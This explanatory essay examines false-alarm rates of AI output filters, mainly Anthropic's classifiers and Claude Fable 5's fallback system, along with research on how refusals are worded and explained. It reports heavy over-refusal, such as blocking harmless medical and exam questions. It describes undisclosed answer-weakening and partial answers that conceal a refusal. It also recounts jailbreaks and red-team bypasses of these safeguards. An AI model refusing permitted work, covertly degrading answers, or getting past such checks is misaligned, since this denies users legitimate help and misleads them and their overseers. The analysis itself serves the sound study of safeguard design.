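Most of the published error rates for filters in public AI services come from Anthropic. It has described two generations of a filter called Constitutional Classifiers and, since June 2026, a much broader filter on its model Claude Fable 5. Their reported refusal rates range from 0.036% to 99.4%, partly because the rates measure different things.

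### From written rules to a running check

In January 2025, Sharma and colleagues presented the first generation of their filter, designed to block help with weapons of mass destruction. Their method starts from a "constitution", a policy that lists forbidden and permitted content. It uses this constitution to train separate classifiers that check the answering model, whereas Constitutional AI uses a written constitution to train the answering model itself.

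The constitution for chemical weapons forbids help with acquiring, making or spreading the most tightly controlled chemicals. Its list of permitted topics is much longer and includes the chemistry of cooking, school laboratory work, and common medications and their uses. The pharmacy's ibuprofen answer would fall under common medications.

A language model trained to answer any request then writes requests on the listed topics, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes accidental refusals. The researchers translate and rephrase the texts to produce more examples, and train the classifiers on them. Changing a rule still requires retraining, as with other trained classifiers, but nobody has to collect and label examples by hand.

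Besides preventing false alarms, the permitted list helped the classifier detect attacks. Adding texts generated from the list improved detection by more than 40% at the same limit on false alarms. This is likely because a classifier trained on plenty of harmless chemistry gives it lower scores, so the operator can lower the threshold.

One classifier reads the request. Another reads the response as it streams and, after each token, estimates the probability that the complete response will be harmful. A single estimate above the threshold stops the response for good. Sharma and colleagues built this into the training by gradually changing which estimate they scored:

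scored estimate = (1 − w) × current estimate + w × highest estimate so far

The weight w rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. Using the highest estimate from the start can make training unstable.

A filter can correctly block a response but do so only after the user has seen harmful text. The researchers ran the system on 10,000 responses to attempts to get past the safeguards, and it blocked 96.7% of them. In 117 cases, or about 1.2% of the attempts, the text a user would have seen before the output classifier stopped the response was already harmful.

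### Who met the first generation's false alarms

On 5,000 random conversations from Anthropic's chat service, Claude.ai, the two classifiers together raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. That is about 19 conversations, so the true figure could plausibly be between 0.2 and 0.55 points. The classifiers also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

The extra refusals were more common for users asking about chemistry, especially at an expert level. The false-positive rate was 1.50% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and 26.05% on chemistry questions from GPQA, which contains graduate-level science. In 1,000 real conversations about chemistry, Claude refused 3.6%, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, about nine times the 0.38% for general traffic. The general figure would therefore be badly misleading for an operator whose users are mostly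 chemists. Sharma and colleagues attribute the errors on expert questions to the classifiers' limited ability to interpret technical material. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these errors at the same level of protection.

In automated tests, Claude with classifiers blocked over 95% of attacks, compared with 14% for Claude alone. The better-known result comes from red-teaming a different filter, a prototype that people were paid to try to break. An estimated 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. No submitted attack got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic.

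The version with the 0.38-point increase covered only chemical weapons, and the red-teamers never attacked it. An improved filter built on the prototype's broader constitution refused about 1.74% of traffic. The first paper therefore doesn't show that one filter could survive thousands of hours of human attack while refusing almost no traffic. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* also mentions a universal jailbreak found in a bug-bounty programme on the first generation. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that gets past the safeguards on most questions in a field.

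The red-teaming also exposed a fault outside the classifiers. In one case, the output classifier correctly flagged a response, but the surrounding software kept sending the user up to 128 more tokens.

### Judging the response together with the request

The first generation of filters judged requests and responses separately. Cunningham and colleagues found that some harmful exchanges got through because the request and the response each looked harmless on their own. In January 2026 they replaced the separate checks with an "exchange classifier", which reads the request and then checks the response in that context as it is generated. This used 50% more computing than the older filter.

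To reduce the computation needed, the researchers put a probe in front of the filter. As a language model writes, it computes thousands of numbers, called activations, for each token. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. Since the model has already computed the activations, the probe adds almost no computation. In the researchers' illustration, a probe takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate language model.

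Training the probe was awkward because each label applied to a whole exchange. Two exchanges can share the same harmless opening when only one later turns harmful, and ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% estimate on that opening. Cunningham and colleagues gave most of the weight to the tokens with the highest scores. Training then didn't penalise the probe for rating the opening as harmless, but it heavily penalised a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange.

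In the final system, the probe screens everything and passes suspicious exchanges to the exchange classifier. The verdict on those depends on a weighted score:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The scores are log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), so zero means a 50% estimate of harm. If the probe's estimate is 90% and the classifier's is 5%, their log-odds are 2.20 and −2.94, and the final score is −0.12, or about 47%. The second-stage classifier can therefore offset a false alarm from the probe, although the probe's score has slightly more weight.

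Cunningham and colleagues ran this system for a month on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, recording its verdicts without acting on them. The first-stage probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05%. About one in 110 escalated exchanges would have ended in a refusal, so the probe could escalate many exchanges without causing many refusals.

| System | Computing cost (first generation = 100) | Share of live traffic refused | Serious weaknesses found by red-teamers |
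|---|---|---|---|
| First generation, rebuilt for comparison | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| Exchange classifier alone | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The paper's headline 40-fold reduction in compute is relative to the exchange classifier alone, and the reduction relative to the first generation is about 29-fold. Anthropic estimates that the added compute is roughly 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4.

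The 87% drop in refusals that Anthropic reports, comparing 0.05% with the 0.38 points from 2025, is less impressive than it looks. The rebuilt first generation, with newer rules and thresholds, refused only 0.073%, and the two intermediate designs refused slightly less than the final one. In its summary, Anthropic also calls 0.05% the refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries. The two rates are probably close because ordinary traffic contains so few violations, though some of the flags may have been correct.

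The red-teaming evidence is encouraging but thin. In about 1,700 hours of testing the final system, testers found no universal jailbreak and one serious weakness, defined as an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. At the first generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would have found between three and four serious weaknesses on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The researchers also changed the target questions and the payments between rounds. The final system may well be stronger than the first generation, but the counts are too small to determine by how much.

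### Fable 5 and the safety margin

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its most capable generally available model at the time, on 9 June 2026. The company worried about the model's skill at hacking and biology. New classifiers checked for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training another model on its answers to copy its abilities). When a classifier fired, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user got a notice. Anthropic calls this a fallback, and it happened in less than 5% of sessions on average.

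The new filter was broad by design. Constitutional Classifiers had targeted weapons, but Fable 5's biology classifier caught most questions about biology and chemistry of any kind. The day after the launch, a journalist asked the model "What is protein?" and got a downgrade, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. The question soon worked normally. (A separate safeguard, which weakened answers about AI development without telling the user, lasted about as long.)

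On 12 June, Anthropic suspended the model after the US government placed export controls on it. The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had got past the model's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic found that the technique unlocked only routine defensive work, but trained another classifier to block it. The new classifier blocked the technique more than 99% of the time, but also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

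Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published just before the model returned on 1 July, explains why the company accepted so many false alarms. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to flag some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls the "safety margin". It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

Like any lower threshold, the margin catches harmful requests that the classifier scores too low. It also means that an attacker who gets slightly past the classifier reaches only requests that were blocked as a precaution, and still has to get much further to reach anything dangerous. When the filter blocks a user's question that falls in the margin, it is working as intended, so a complaint that the question was harmless doesn't identify a malfunction.

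Fallback makes a lower blocking threshold easier to justify, because a false alarm does less harm when the user still gets an answer from a somewhat weaker model. But Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that developers who build on the model through Anthropic's API, the interface for other companies' software, have to switch fallback on themselves. If the pharmacy built its assistant on Fable 5 and missed this setting, a customer whose question set off a classifier would get no answer from the model.

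### What outside testers ran into

*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* used the API without fallback in July. Fable 5 refused 17.4% of the questions in MedQA, which come from medical exams, and 20.0% of those in PubMedQA, which are about research abstracts. On RareBench, which asks for a diagnosis from a list of symptoms, it refused 1,115 of 1,122 cases. Two earlier Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5 refused none of the RareBench cases and at most 0.4% of the questions in the other text sets.

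The researchers found that 92.3% of the refused MedQA questions were about basic science, compared with 45.1% of the answered ones. On RareBench, the filter stopped nearly all cases of inherited metabolic disease in children but let through many cases of autoimmune disease in adults. Removing the clinical role-play from the request made little difference, as 90.7% of the refused cases failed again. The filter was also inconsistent. Of three Marfan syndrome cases in one part of the set, the system answered two and refused one.

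The cybersecurity classifier made stranger mistakes, refusing puzzles made only of zeros and ones. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) gave Fable 5 these puzzles, which had no code or instructions hidden in them, and the classifier refused 16%. It refused most often when a puzzle gave few examples and the pattern was still ambiguous. With four examples it refused 35 of 120 puzzles, and with eight it refused 12. On the final attempt, Fable 5 solved 99% of the puzzles it answered, or 89% when refusals were counted as failures.

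Companies that rank AI models had to decide how to score such refusals. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, reports that Artificial Analysis found Opus 4.8 had answered about 8% of the tasks in its index for Fable 5, and published a score that combined both models' answers. Vals AI published one set of scores that included Opus 4.8's answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. Counting refusals as failures barely changed Fable 5's overall score, from 75.14% to 74.92%, but on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, it lowered the score from 93.18% to 55.56% and the model's rank from second to 94th.

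The score could fall only on questions that Fable 5's filter blocked and Opus 4.8 then answered correctly, so a fall of this size means the filter blocked at least 37.6% of the set. These are graduate-level exam questions with no harmful purpose. A user who asked them in an app would usually have received a good answer from Opus 4.8, and the false alarm would have harmed that user only to the extent that Fable 5's answer would have been better.

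A benchmark score for Fable 5 could describe the model alone, the model with its filter, or a mixture of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the filter intervened in about 35% of them. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6% on tasks where the filter brought in Opus 4.8. The intervention may have caused some of that gap, but the two groups contained different tasks.

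### The August rewrite

On 7 August, Anthropic narrowed the biology filter. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), researchers spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, and consulted experts inside and outside the company. They then produced new training texts and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%.

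Here a public service uses the first generation's method, in which people edit a written policy. People asking about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork benefited most. Questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5. The pharmacy's overdose answer is close to toxicology, so the pharmacy would have to test whether its emergency questions still set off the filter.

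An 85% fall in fallbacks doesn't show how far false alarms fell or whether misses rose. Suppose the old classifier produced 1,000 biology fallbacks, 900 on harmless questions and 100 on topics Anthropic wants to restrict. If the new one produces 150 and still catches all 100 restricted questions, false alarms have fallen from 900 to 50. If it catches only 50 of them, false alarms have fallen to 100 and there are 50 new misses. Anthropic checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but gave no miss rate.

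Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions, and roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for some users. The 85% figure probably reflects the improvement made in August, since Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describes its biological safeguards as the same as Fable 5's. The cybersecurity filter did change, and it blocked far fewer defensive coding tasks than Fable 5's had at launch, though still more than Opus 5's.

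The System Card also reports that Fable 5.1 refused 0% of harmless requests about sensitive subjects through the API and 0.34% on Claude.ai. Anthropic measured both rates with the production classifiers switched off, so they reflect the model's own refusals, not the filter's false alarms. The original Fable 5 refused 0.01% and 0.59% on the same test, yet its classifiers stopped at least 37.6% of GPQA Diamond questions.

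### Why 0.05% and 5% are not comparable

Fable 5's filter was certainly broader than the one Anthropic had tested six months earlier, but not necessarily 100 times as likely to flag an exchange, because the two figures have different denominators. Cunningham and colleagues counted exchanges, while Anthropic's launch figure counts sessions, each of which can contain many exchanges. If 5% of sessions had a fallback and each affected session had one flag, the filter flagged 5% of exchanges if every session had one exchange, but 0.25% if every session had 20.

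The average session length wouldn't be enough for an exact conversion, because one flag can make later flags more or less likely. After a fallback, the conversation stays with the Opus model by default, so Fable 5's classifiers may never see the user's later questions. If the user switches back to Fable 5, a flagged question that is still in the conversation can set off the filter again, because the classifiers check everything the model reads, including earlier messages, files and search results.

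A fallback rate differs from a false-positive rate because it includes correct catches in the numerator and every session, harmful or not, in the denominator. Suppose a filter triggers a fallback in 450 of 10,000 sessions and misses no violations. If 50 sessions broke the policy, the false-positive rate is 400 ÷ 9,950, or 4.0%. If 300 did, it is 150 ÷ 9,700, or 1.5%.

The split between correct fallbacks and false alarms depends on what counts as a violation. A vaccine researcher whose virology question triggered the fallback would call it a false alarm. Anthropic would call it correct, because it wants such questions to fall back since somebody else could misuse the answers.

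| Published figure | What it counts | Which side of the exchange the filter checked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38 points (2025) | Extra refusals per conversation | Request and response, separately |
| 1.2% (2025) | Attacks that the filter stopped too late | Response |
| 0.05% (January 2026) | Flags per exchange | Response, read with the request |
| Under 5% (June 2026) | Sessions with a fallback | Either |
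| 12.4% (July 2026) | Refusals of questions in MedXpertQA, a specialist medical exam | Mostly requests |

The last row best shows how much of Fable 5's filtering happened on the output side. Of the 305 refusals on MedXpertQA, 266 contained no text, which suggests that a classifier stopped the request before the model wrote anything. The other 39, about one in eight, contained substantial clinical reasoning, so the block came after the model had started to answer. Most of the complaints about Fable 5 therefore concern a filter on requests and are weak evidence about how a filter that judged only responses would perform.

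Anthropic apparently knows its false-positive rates in more detail than it publishes. According to its help page, it charges for some blocked requests in biology, distillation and AI development to discourage coordinated attacks, and these categories had the lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026. This implies that cybersecurity had a higher rate, but the page gives no percentages.

### Checks after the answer, and other companies

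Anthropic also has a check that runs after the answer and doesn't block it. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes adding a short instruction after each of Claude's responses, asking it to assess the conversation. Claude returns the type of harm, a priority for human review, whether it refused, and a one-sentence explanation. On Fable 5, this flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a 1% false-positive rate.

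The 78% figure measures agreement with another model's verdicts, not the share of real misuse caught. A false-positive rate of 1% would be high for a filter that blocks people, but it is easier to tolerate in a system that selects conversations for a closer look, because a harmless user never notices the mistake.

OpenAI and Google don't appear to have published comparable false-alarm rates for the filters on their public services. Cunningham and colleagues describe OpenAI's design as also having two stages, with a fast classifier that picks out sensitive topics such as biology and a second that uses more compute to examine what the first finds. They give no error rates for this design.

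Outside tests fill little of the gap. GPT-5 refused 0.0% of the questions in the biomedical study's text sets, which shows that a public service could answer them without the refusals that Fable 5 produced. But the study didn't separate the effect of GPT-5's training from that of any filter around it, and OpenAI has released stronger models since. The most direct evidence for Google comes from Jordan's August test, in which an output filter stopped Gemini 3.1 Pro only three times. A count that low could come from an accurate filter or from one that rarely blocks anything.

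## Refusing with an explanation: what users gain and whether the reason is true

Once a filter has blocked an answer, the user has to see something in its place. The dizzy man asked whether to take fewer of his blood-pressure tablets, and the pharmacy could send him any of these messages instead of the dose answer:

- A bare refusal: "I can't answer that."
- A refusal with a reason: "I can't tell you whether to take less, because this service doesn't advise on individual treatment."
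- A redirection: "I can't advise on your dose, but I can explain how these tablets work or help you reach a pharmacist today."
- A partial answer: "Dizziness has many possible causes, and some people notice it with blood-pressure tablets. Doctors consider several things when they set a dose."

*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is the source of the four types. It defines a partial answer as one that looks cooperative but is deliberately vague or incomplete, and that contains no statement of refusal. The man could not tell from such an answer that the filter had withheld anything.

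The first three can be stock sentences. A partial answer has to fit the question, so a model has to write it, and the filter has to check the new text too.

### How people react to being refused

Zheng and colleagues had 480 people in the United States rate eight replies each, 3,840 in all. Each person used four chatbots, which covered offensive language, dangerous topics, false information and privacy. Each chatbot received two neutral-sounding questions, and the participant imagined a harmless motive for one and a harmful motive for the other. For example, someone asking for classic jokes might be compiling a coffee-table book or looking for material to offend a particular group. One question got a full answer and the other got one of the four refusals, all written in advance by GPT-4o.

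People rated full answers highest, even when playing someone with a harmful purpose, and bare refusals lowest. Partial answers scored lower than full answers on helpfulness, satisfaction, transparency and willingness to use the system again, but the drop was less than half as large as for bare refusals. Redirections and refusals that gave a reason scored between partial answers and bare refusals, and refusals with a reason did slightly better than redirections, mainly on transparency.

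Oddly, participants rated a partial answer that conceals a refusal as more transparent about its decision-making than a reply that says "I can't answer that". They could judge only what was on the screen, and nothing in a partial answer shows that something was withheld. The study is good evidence that people dislike being refused, but weak evidence that they would accept concealment if they found out.

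For the dizzy man, the partial answer might also be the most dangerous of the four. After a bare refusal, he at least knows he has to ask someone else, but after a partial answer he might decide that dizziness is normal and do nothing. People playing a role in a survey don't face that risk, so their ratings can't reflect it.

The pharmacy could give him the same general information and openly say that it can't advise on his dose. The closest response in the study was the redirection, but its sample wording only offers to suggest general resources. So we can't tell from the study how much of the partial answer's advantage came from the information and how much from hiding the refusal.

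How often people see refusals also matters. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 people a mix of correct and false answers to 18 general-knowledge questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. One group saw no refusals, and the other four saw either two or four, with or without a reason. People rated their satisfaction with each reply from 1 to 5.

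| Refusals among the 18 replies | Satisfaction with a refusal, no reason given | Satisfaction with a refusal, reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| 4 | 1.24 | 1.41 |

Giving a reason clearly helped when refusals were rare, but when they were twice as common, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. Repetition may explain part of the drop. The study used only two reasons, so people who saw four refusals instead of two read each reason twice. A filter with stock explanations would have the same problem.

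A well-tuned filter would refuse most people much less often than this. But the nurse who keeps asking about overdoses could easily be refused four times in 18, and by then a polite stock sentence may not help her much.

The study's results may not carry over to filters that enforce policies, because none of its refusals involved a rule. The system said either that it couldn't find enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information. People learn something about the question from either reason, and nobody is blamed. A policy refusal such as "This service doesn't advise on individual treatment" describes a choice the pharmacy made, and a customer may resent that choice even when he understands it.

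People rated even the best refusals poorly. They preferred false answers to refusals, although they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones. They also thought answers from a system that sometimes refused were no more accurate than answers from one that never did. An operator who maximised user satisfaction would therefore let the model make things up and block none of its answers.

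Satisfaction also doesn't measure most of the ways a reason can help users, because nobody in either experiment could respond to a refusal by rewording the question, complaining, or asking a pharmacist.

### The reasons that models give

By default, models mostly give moral reasons for refusing. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful requests to 16 models and examined the refusals. They first checked GPT-5.5's labels against human labels, which matched for 72 of 77 refusals, and then used it to classify the reasons.

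| Reason given | Share of refusals | How it might sound at the pharmacy |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | 70% | "It would be irresponsible to change your dose without medical advice." |
| None | 23% | "I can't help with that." |
| Policy | 6% | "This service doesn't advise on individual treatment." |
| Inability | 1% | "I don't have access to your medical records." |

Models differed widely in whether they explained their refusals. Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92% of its refusals, while the older GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its own. Models that OpenAI and Anthropic released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of refusals, but by early 2026 the figure had fallen to between 0% and 4%. Across all models, 39% of refusals also offered some safer help, which is close to the openly partial answer that the pharmacy might want.

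All 200 requests were harmful, so giving a moral reason for refusing may often have been fair. It is less fair to a man who feels dizzy and asks about his tablets. It may also harm people who already feel ashamed. About 40% of refusals concerning suicide and self-harm criticised the request or the intention behind it, although clinical guidance recommends a non-judgemental attitude. This is a concern for a pharmacy that handles questions about overdoses.

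The study didn't measure how users felt about these refusals. Nahar and colleagues cite research by Pasch in which users rated refusals made on ethical grounds much lower than ordinary responses, but that comparison doesn't show whether users disliked the moralising or the refusal itself.

These were the models' own refusals. When a separate filter blocks a finished answer, the true reason is nearly always the policy, because the checker decided that the answer broke a rule the operator wrote. "I don't have enough information to answer" would be false, because the model had already answered. Citing the policy also shows the customer that the pharmacy is responsible, so they can dispute the policy there.

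It can be hard to tell from outside which part of a system refused. Anthropic uses the label "refusal" both when a classifier blocks something and when the model itself declines, and developers have to check a separate category field to see which classifier acted. Zhang, Guan and colleagues found in *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) that a filter's share of a system's refusals in tests can range from 0% to 99%, depending on the setup.

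### Whether the stated reason caused the block

A reason can be correct about an answer without explaining why the filter blocked it, and such a reason may not help the user predict what else the filter will block. The dose answer breaks the pharmacy's rule against recommending a dose, but suppose the checker flagged it because it mentioned blood pressure. The man reads that the service doesn't advise on individual treatment, so he asks what a normal blood pressure is, and the filter blocks that answer too.

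A stated reason can also be the true cause of a refusal without justifying it. For example, a word-list filter can block the overdose answer because it contains "kill" and accurately cite that word as the reason.

Explicit conditions make the reason for a refusal easy to report. *Sorry, I Can't Do That* (Briggs and Scheutz, 2015) described a mechanism that let a robot reject an instruction and explain why. According to EEJournal's *Researchers teaching robots how to best reject orders from humans*, the decision depends on "felicity conditions", a term from linguistics. These conditions include understanding what somebody wants and being able to do it. *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'*, by Briggs, Williams and colleagues, later considered commands that would break a moral or social norm.

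Suppose someone tells a robot to walk forward, and its sensors detect no floor ahead. Its program checks whether the robot is able to walk, then whether it can do so safely. The second check fails, so the robot refuses and reports which condition failed. The report gives the true reason for the refusal because the same failed check produced both. This holds even if the sensor is broken and there is a floor ahead.

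A learned checker has no such list of checks for an engineer to inspect. If it gives its verdict before its explanation, the explanation can't have influenced the verdict. The model may just be writing a plausible account of why that kind of answer would break that kind of policy. When a checker reasons before its verdict, as gpt-oss-safeguard does, the reasoning can affect the verdict, but it may still leave out other things that affected it. Checkers also often name the wrong rules, as the exact-match scores on SafePyramid show.

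Some systems avoid part of the problem by giving a broad reason. Anthropic's developer guide, *Refusals and fallback*, explains that a block returns the policy area that triggered the classifier and a short explanation, such as "This request was declined because it could enable cyber harm." The policy area should be reliable, since it identifies which classifier fired, but the explanation is less reliable. For the harmless puzzles of zeros and ones that Fable 5's filter blocked, a similar explanation would have correctly indicated which classifier fired but falsely implied that the puzzles could enable harm.

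### Deleting a rule and reordering the rest

Researchers can test whether a verdict depends on a rule by removing the rule. Li and colleagues, who built LPG, took cases that violated a policy and deleted only the rules each case broke. The remaining policy no longer forbade anything in the case, so the correct verdict became "safe". They also reordered the rules and counted how many individual verdicts stayed the same.

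| Checker | Verdict changed to "safe" after the deletion | Verdict stayed the same when the order changed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, a general model | 64% | 79.6% |
| Qwen3-4B with written reasoning | 82% | 89.1% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 36% | 86.7% |
| GuardReasoner-3B, which writes out its reasoning | Not tested | 65.7% |

DynaGuard, which its makers trained to apply written policies, did worst on the deletion test. In nearly two-thirds of the cases, it didn't change its verdict to "safe" when the broken rule was deleted. If a filter using DynaGuard had told users "blocked under rule 7", it would have blocked many of them without rule 7 too.

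This doesn't prove that DynaGuard ignored the rule. It may have applied rule 7 correctly and also misread rule 8 as forbidding the same thing, so that either rule was enough for the verdict. When Li and colleagues deleted the whole policy, all three checkers called nearly everything safe. The researchers suspect that checkers fall back on general ideas of harm from their training, but if those ideas were enough on their own, the checkers should have kept flagging the same cases. The rules left after one is deleted therefore seem to play some part. A checker may apply a neighbouring rule too broadly, or treat the presence of any list as a sign that something on it applies.

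A verdict that does change is more reassuring because it shows that something in the deleted text mattered, though that could be one word that happened to match the response. The test measured only verdicts, so it can expose a misleading explanation but can't confirm that an explanation is true. The three checkers also didn't all flag the same cases, so the percentages rank them imperfectly. The most useful comparison is between the two versions of Qwen3-4B. Writing out its reasoning raised the model's rate from 64% to 82%, which suggests that reasoning first makes the verdict depend more on the rules.

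When reordering the rules changes a checker's verdict, something irrelevant has helped decide it, and the explanation probably won't mention that. This happened in about one case in eight for DynaGuard and one in three for GuardReasoner. The content of the rules may still have affected these verdicts, since a slight bias toward rules near the top could be enough to change the result in a borderline case. Some changes may also be random, and running the same order twice would show how many.

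A checker can also give a stable verdict based on the wrong rule. DynaGuard was fairly consistent when the order changed but did poorly when a rule was removed, although the two tests used different collections of cases. An operator who ran only the reordering test might have trusted its explanations too much. All four checkers have eight billion parameters or fewer, and larger models may do better on both tests.

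The pharmacy could run the deletion test on its own filter. After each block, it would run the checker again without the cited rule. If the verdict changed to "safe", the customer would get the reason. If it didn't, he would get a message without a rule, and a pharmacist would look at the case later. The extra runs would add little computation where blocks are rare.

### Fable 5's undisclosed safeguard

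For a short time in June 2026, Anthropic limited some of Claude Fable 5's answers without telling users. At launch, it notified users when the model's other filters triggered a fallback, but not when its safeguards acted on requests about frontier AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. Anthropic wrote in the original system card, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make its answer less effective, for example by modifying the prompt or steering the model's internal activity.

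Anthropic worried about speeding up other developers who might build similarly risky systems without similar safeguards. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic. AI researchers and developers objected within hours of the launch. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage". Some critics were safety experts who usually side with the company.

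By the next day, Anthropic had changed the policy so that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Claude Opus 4.8 and developers would receive a reason. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes the company's explanation for hiding the safeguard: "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust". According to the company, making them robust takes time, whereas it could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly and launch quickly with very few false positives.

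The argument makes sense up to a point. A visible filter needs a wider safety margin than a hidden one because people can learn much more about its limits when they can tell it has acted. Anthropic did warn that users might see more false positives as it refined the visible version.

But hiding the safeguard also makes each false alarm more harmful, which a count of false alarms doesn't measure. A researcher who gets a refusal loses a little time and asks elsewhere, while one who gets a secretly weakened answer may build on it for weeks. If hiding the safeguard cut false alarms from 100 to 10 but made each one 20 times as harmful, the total harm would double. Nobody outside the company could have checked the number of false alarms either, because the people affected wouldn't have known to complain.

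The harm would also have spread beyond the 0.03%. Every model makes mistakes, and a user who knew about the policy couldn't have told a deliberately weakened answer from an ordinary mistake. An AI researcher who got a poor answer from Fable 5 would have had reason to wonder whether it had been weakened, even if no safeguard had acted.

Anthropic called its choice "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. It said users should be able to see which safeguards apply to them and why.

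A weakened answer given without notice closely resembles the partial answers that Zheng and colleagues' participants rated highly. Those participants didn't learn that a reply was a disguised refusal, whereas Fable 5's users read about the policy on its first day. The policy's critics were mostly professionals defending their own work, so their anger doesn't show how a pharmacy's customers would react. But it does suggest that people may stop rating concealed refusals highly once they discover them.

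### What a reason is for, and what it gives away

Willison welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should drop this category of refusal. People can object to such a rule only if they know it exists.

A reason can also help someone rephrase a legitimate request. For example, one filter in Anthropic's guide blocks requests for the model to reproduce its internal reasoning in its answer. Developers often make these requests by accident, through an instruction buried in a template. The category helps them find the instruction, and the guide suggests asking for a short explanation of the answer instead. "Could enable cyber harm" is much less helpful to someone whose request was harmless, and the guide acknowledges that harmless security work can set off the cyber filter. If a refusal fits none of the named categories, both the category and the explanation are empty.

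The stated reason has to be the real cause of the block if the customer is going to use it to reword the question, but for an appeal it matters more whether the answer really broke the rule. Appealing an output filter's decision is awkward because the customer hasn't seen the blocked answer. The dizzy man, for example, can't argue that the draft was only general information. Someone at the pharmacy has to read it for him, so the message should tell him how to ask for that.

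The explanation also can't simply describe the draft. "I withheld an answer that told you to halve your tablet" would give him the advice the filter blocked. A checker's rationale often refers to details of the answer, so the pharmacy shouldn't pass it on unchecked. The pharmacy could filter the explanation too, or write a stock sentence for each rule and use the checker only to choose between them. Stock sentences are safer, but the nurse may get tired of them.

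Staff need more detail than customers. If a pharmacist finds that 80 of last month's 100 false alarms came from rule 1, she knows which rule to rewrite. But if the checker tends to cite rule 1 when something else caused the block, she will rewrite the wrong rule and the false alarms will continue. A private log can hold the draft, the score, the cited rule and the result of the deletion test without showing them to the customer.

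The main argument for saying less to users is that a reason also helps people who want to get past the filter. Even a bare refusal reveals that a request went too far, so naming a broad policy area adds fairly little, but quoting the offending phrase or publishing the score would reveal much more. Designers of a filter against weapons instructions have good reason to name only the policy area, because one person who learns the filter's limits could do enormous damage.

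The pharmacy has much less to hide and could publish all four rules and lose very little. A customer who talks the assistant into giving him a dose mainly endangers himself, and most customers who read the dosing rule will just ask a pharmacist.

### When the law requires a reason

Article 17 of the European Union's Digital Services Act already requires social networks, marketplaces and other services that host users' content to explain their moderation decisions. When a service removes or restricts content because it is illegal or breaks the terms of service, it must give the user a clear and specific statement of reasons. The statement must include the facts behind the decision, the law or term that the content broke, whether the service used automated tools, and how the user can challenge the decision. Larger platforms must also handle complaints, and they can't decide them with automated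 tools alone.

This duty probably doesn't cover the pharmacy's filter, though it looks like what a customer would want from it. Article 17 concerns information that the user provided. The dose answer came from the pharmacy's own assistant, so withholding it doesn't restrict anything the customer posted. Treating a chatbot that searches the web as a search engine wouldn't change this, since the article covers hosting services.

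The case is less clear when a company acts on what the user typed. The user supplies the request, and many chatbots store conversations, so a lawyer could argue that the company must give a statement of reasons when it blocks a request or suspends an account for breaking the terms. That argument depends on whether the chatbot counts as a hosting service for this purpose. It is stronger for material that users publish through the company, such as a shared conversation or a custom assistant that anyone can open.

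The Act would therefore probably require the pharmacy to give the dizzy man a reason if it ran a public forum and deleted his post about his tablets. But if its output filter withholds the assistant's answer to the same question, the Act probably lets it say "I can't answer that" without giving a reason.

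## What no output check can guarantee

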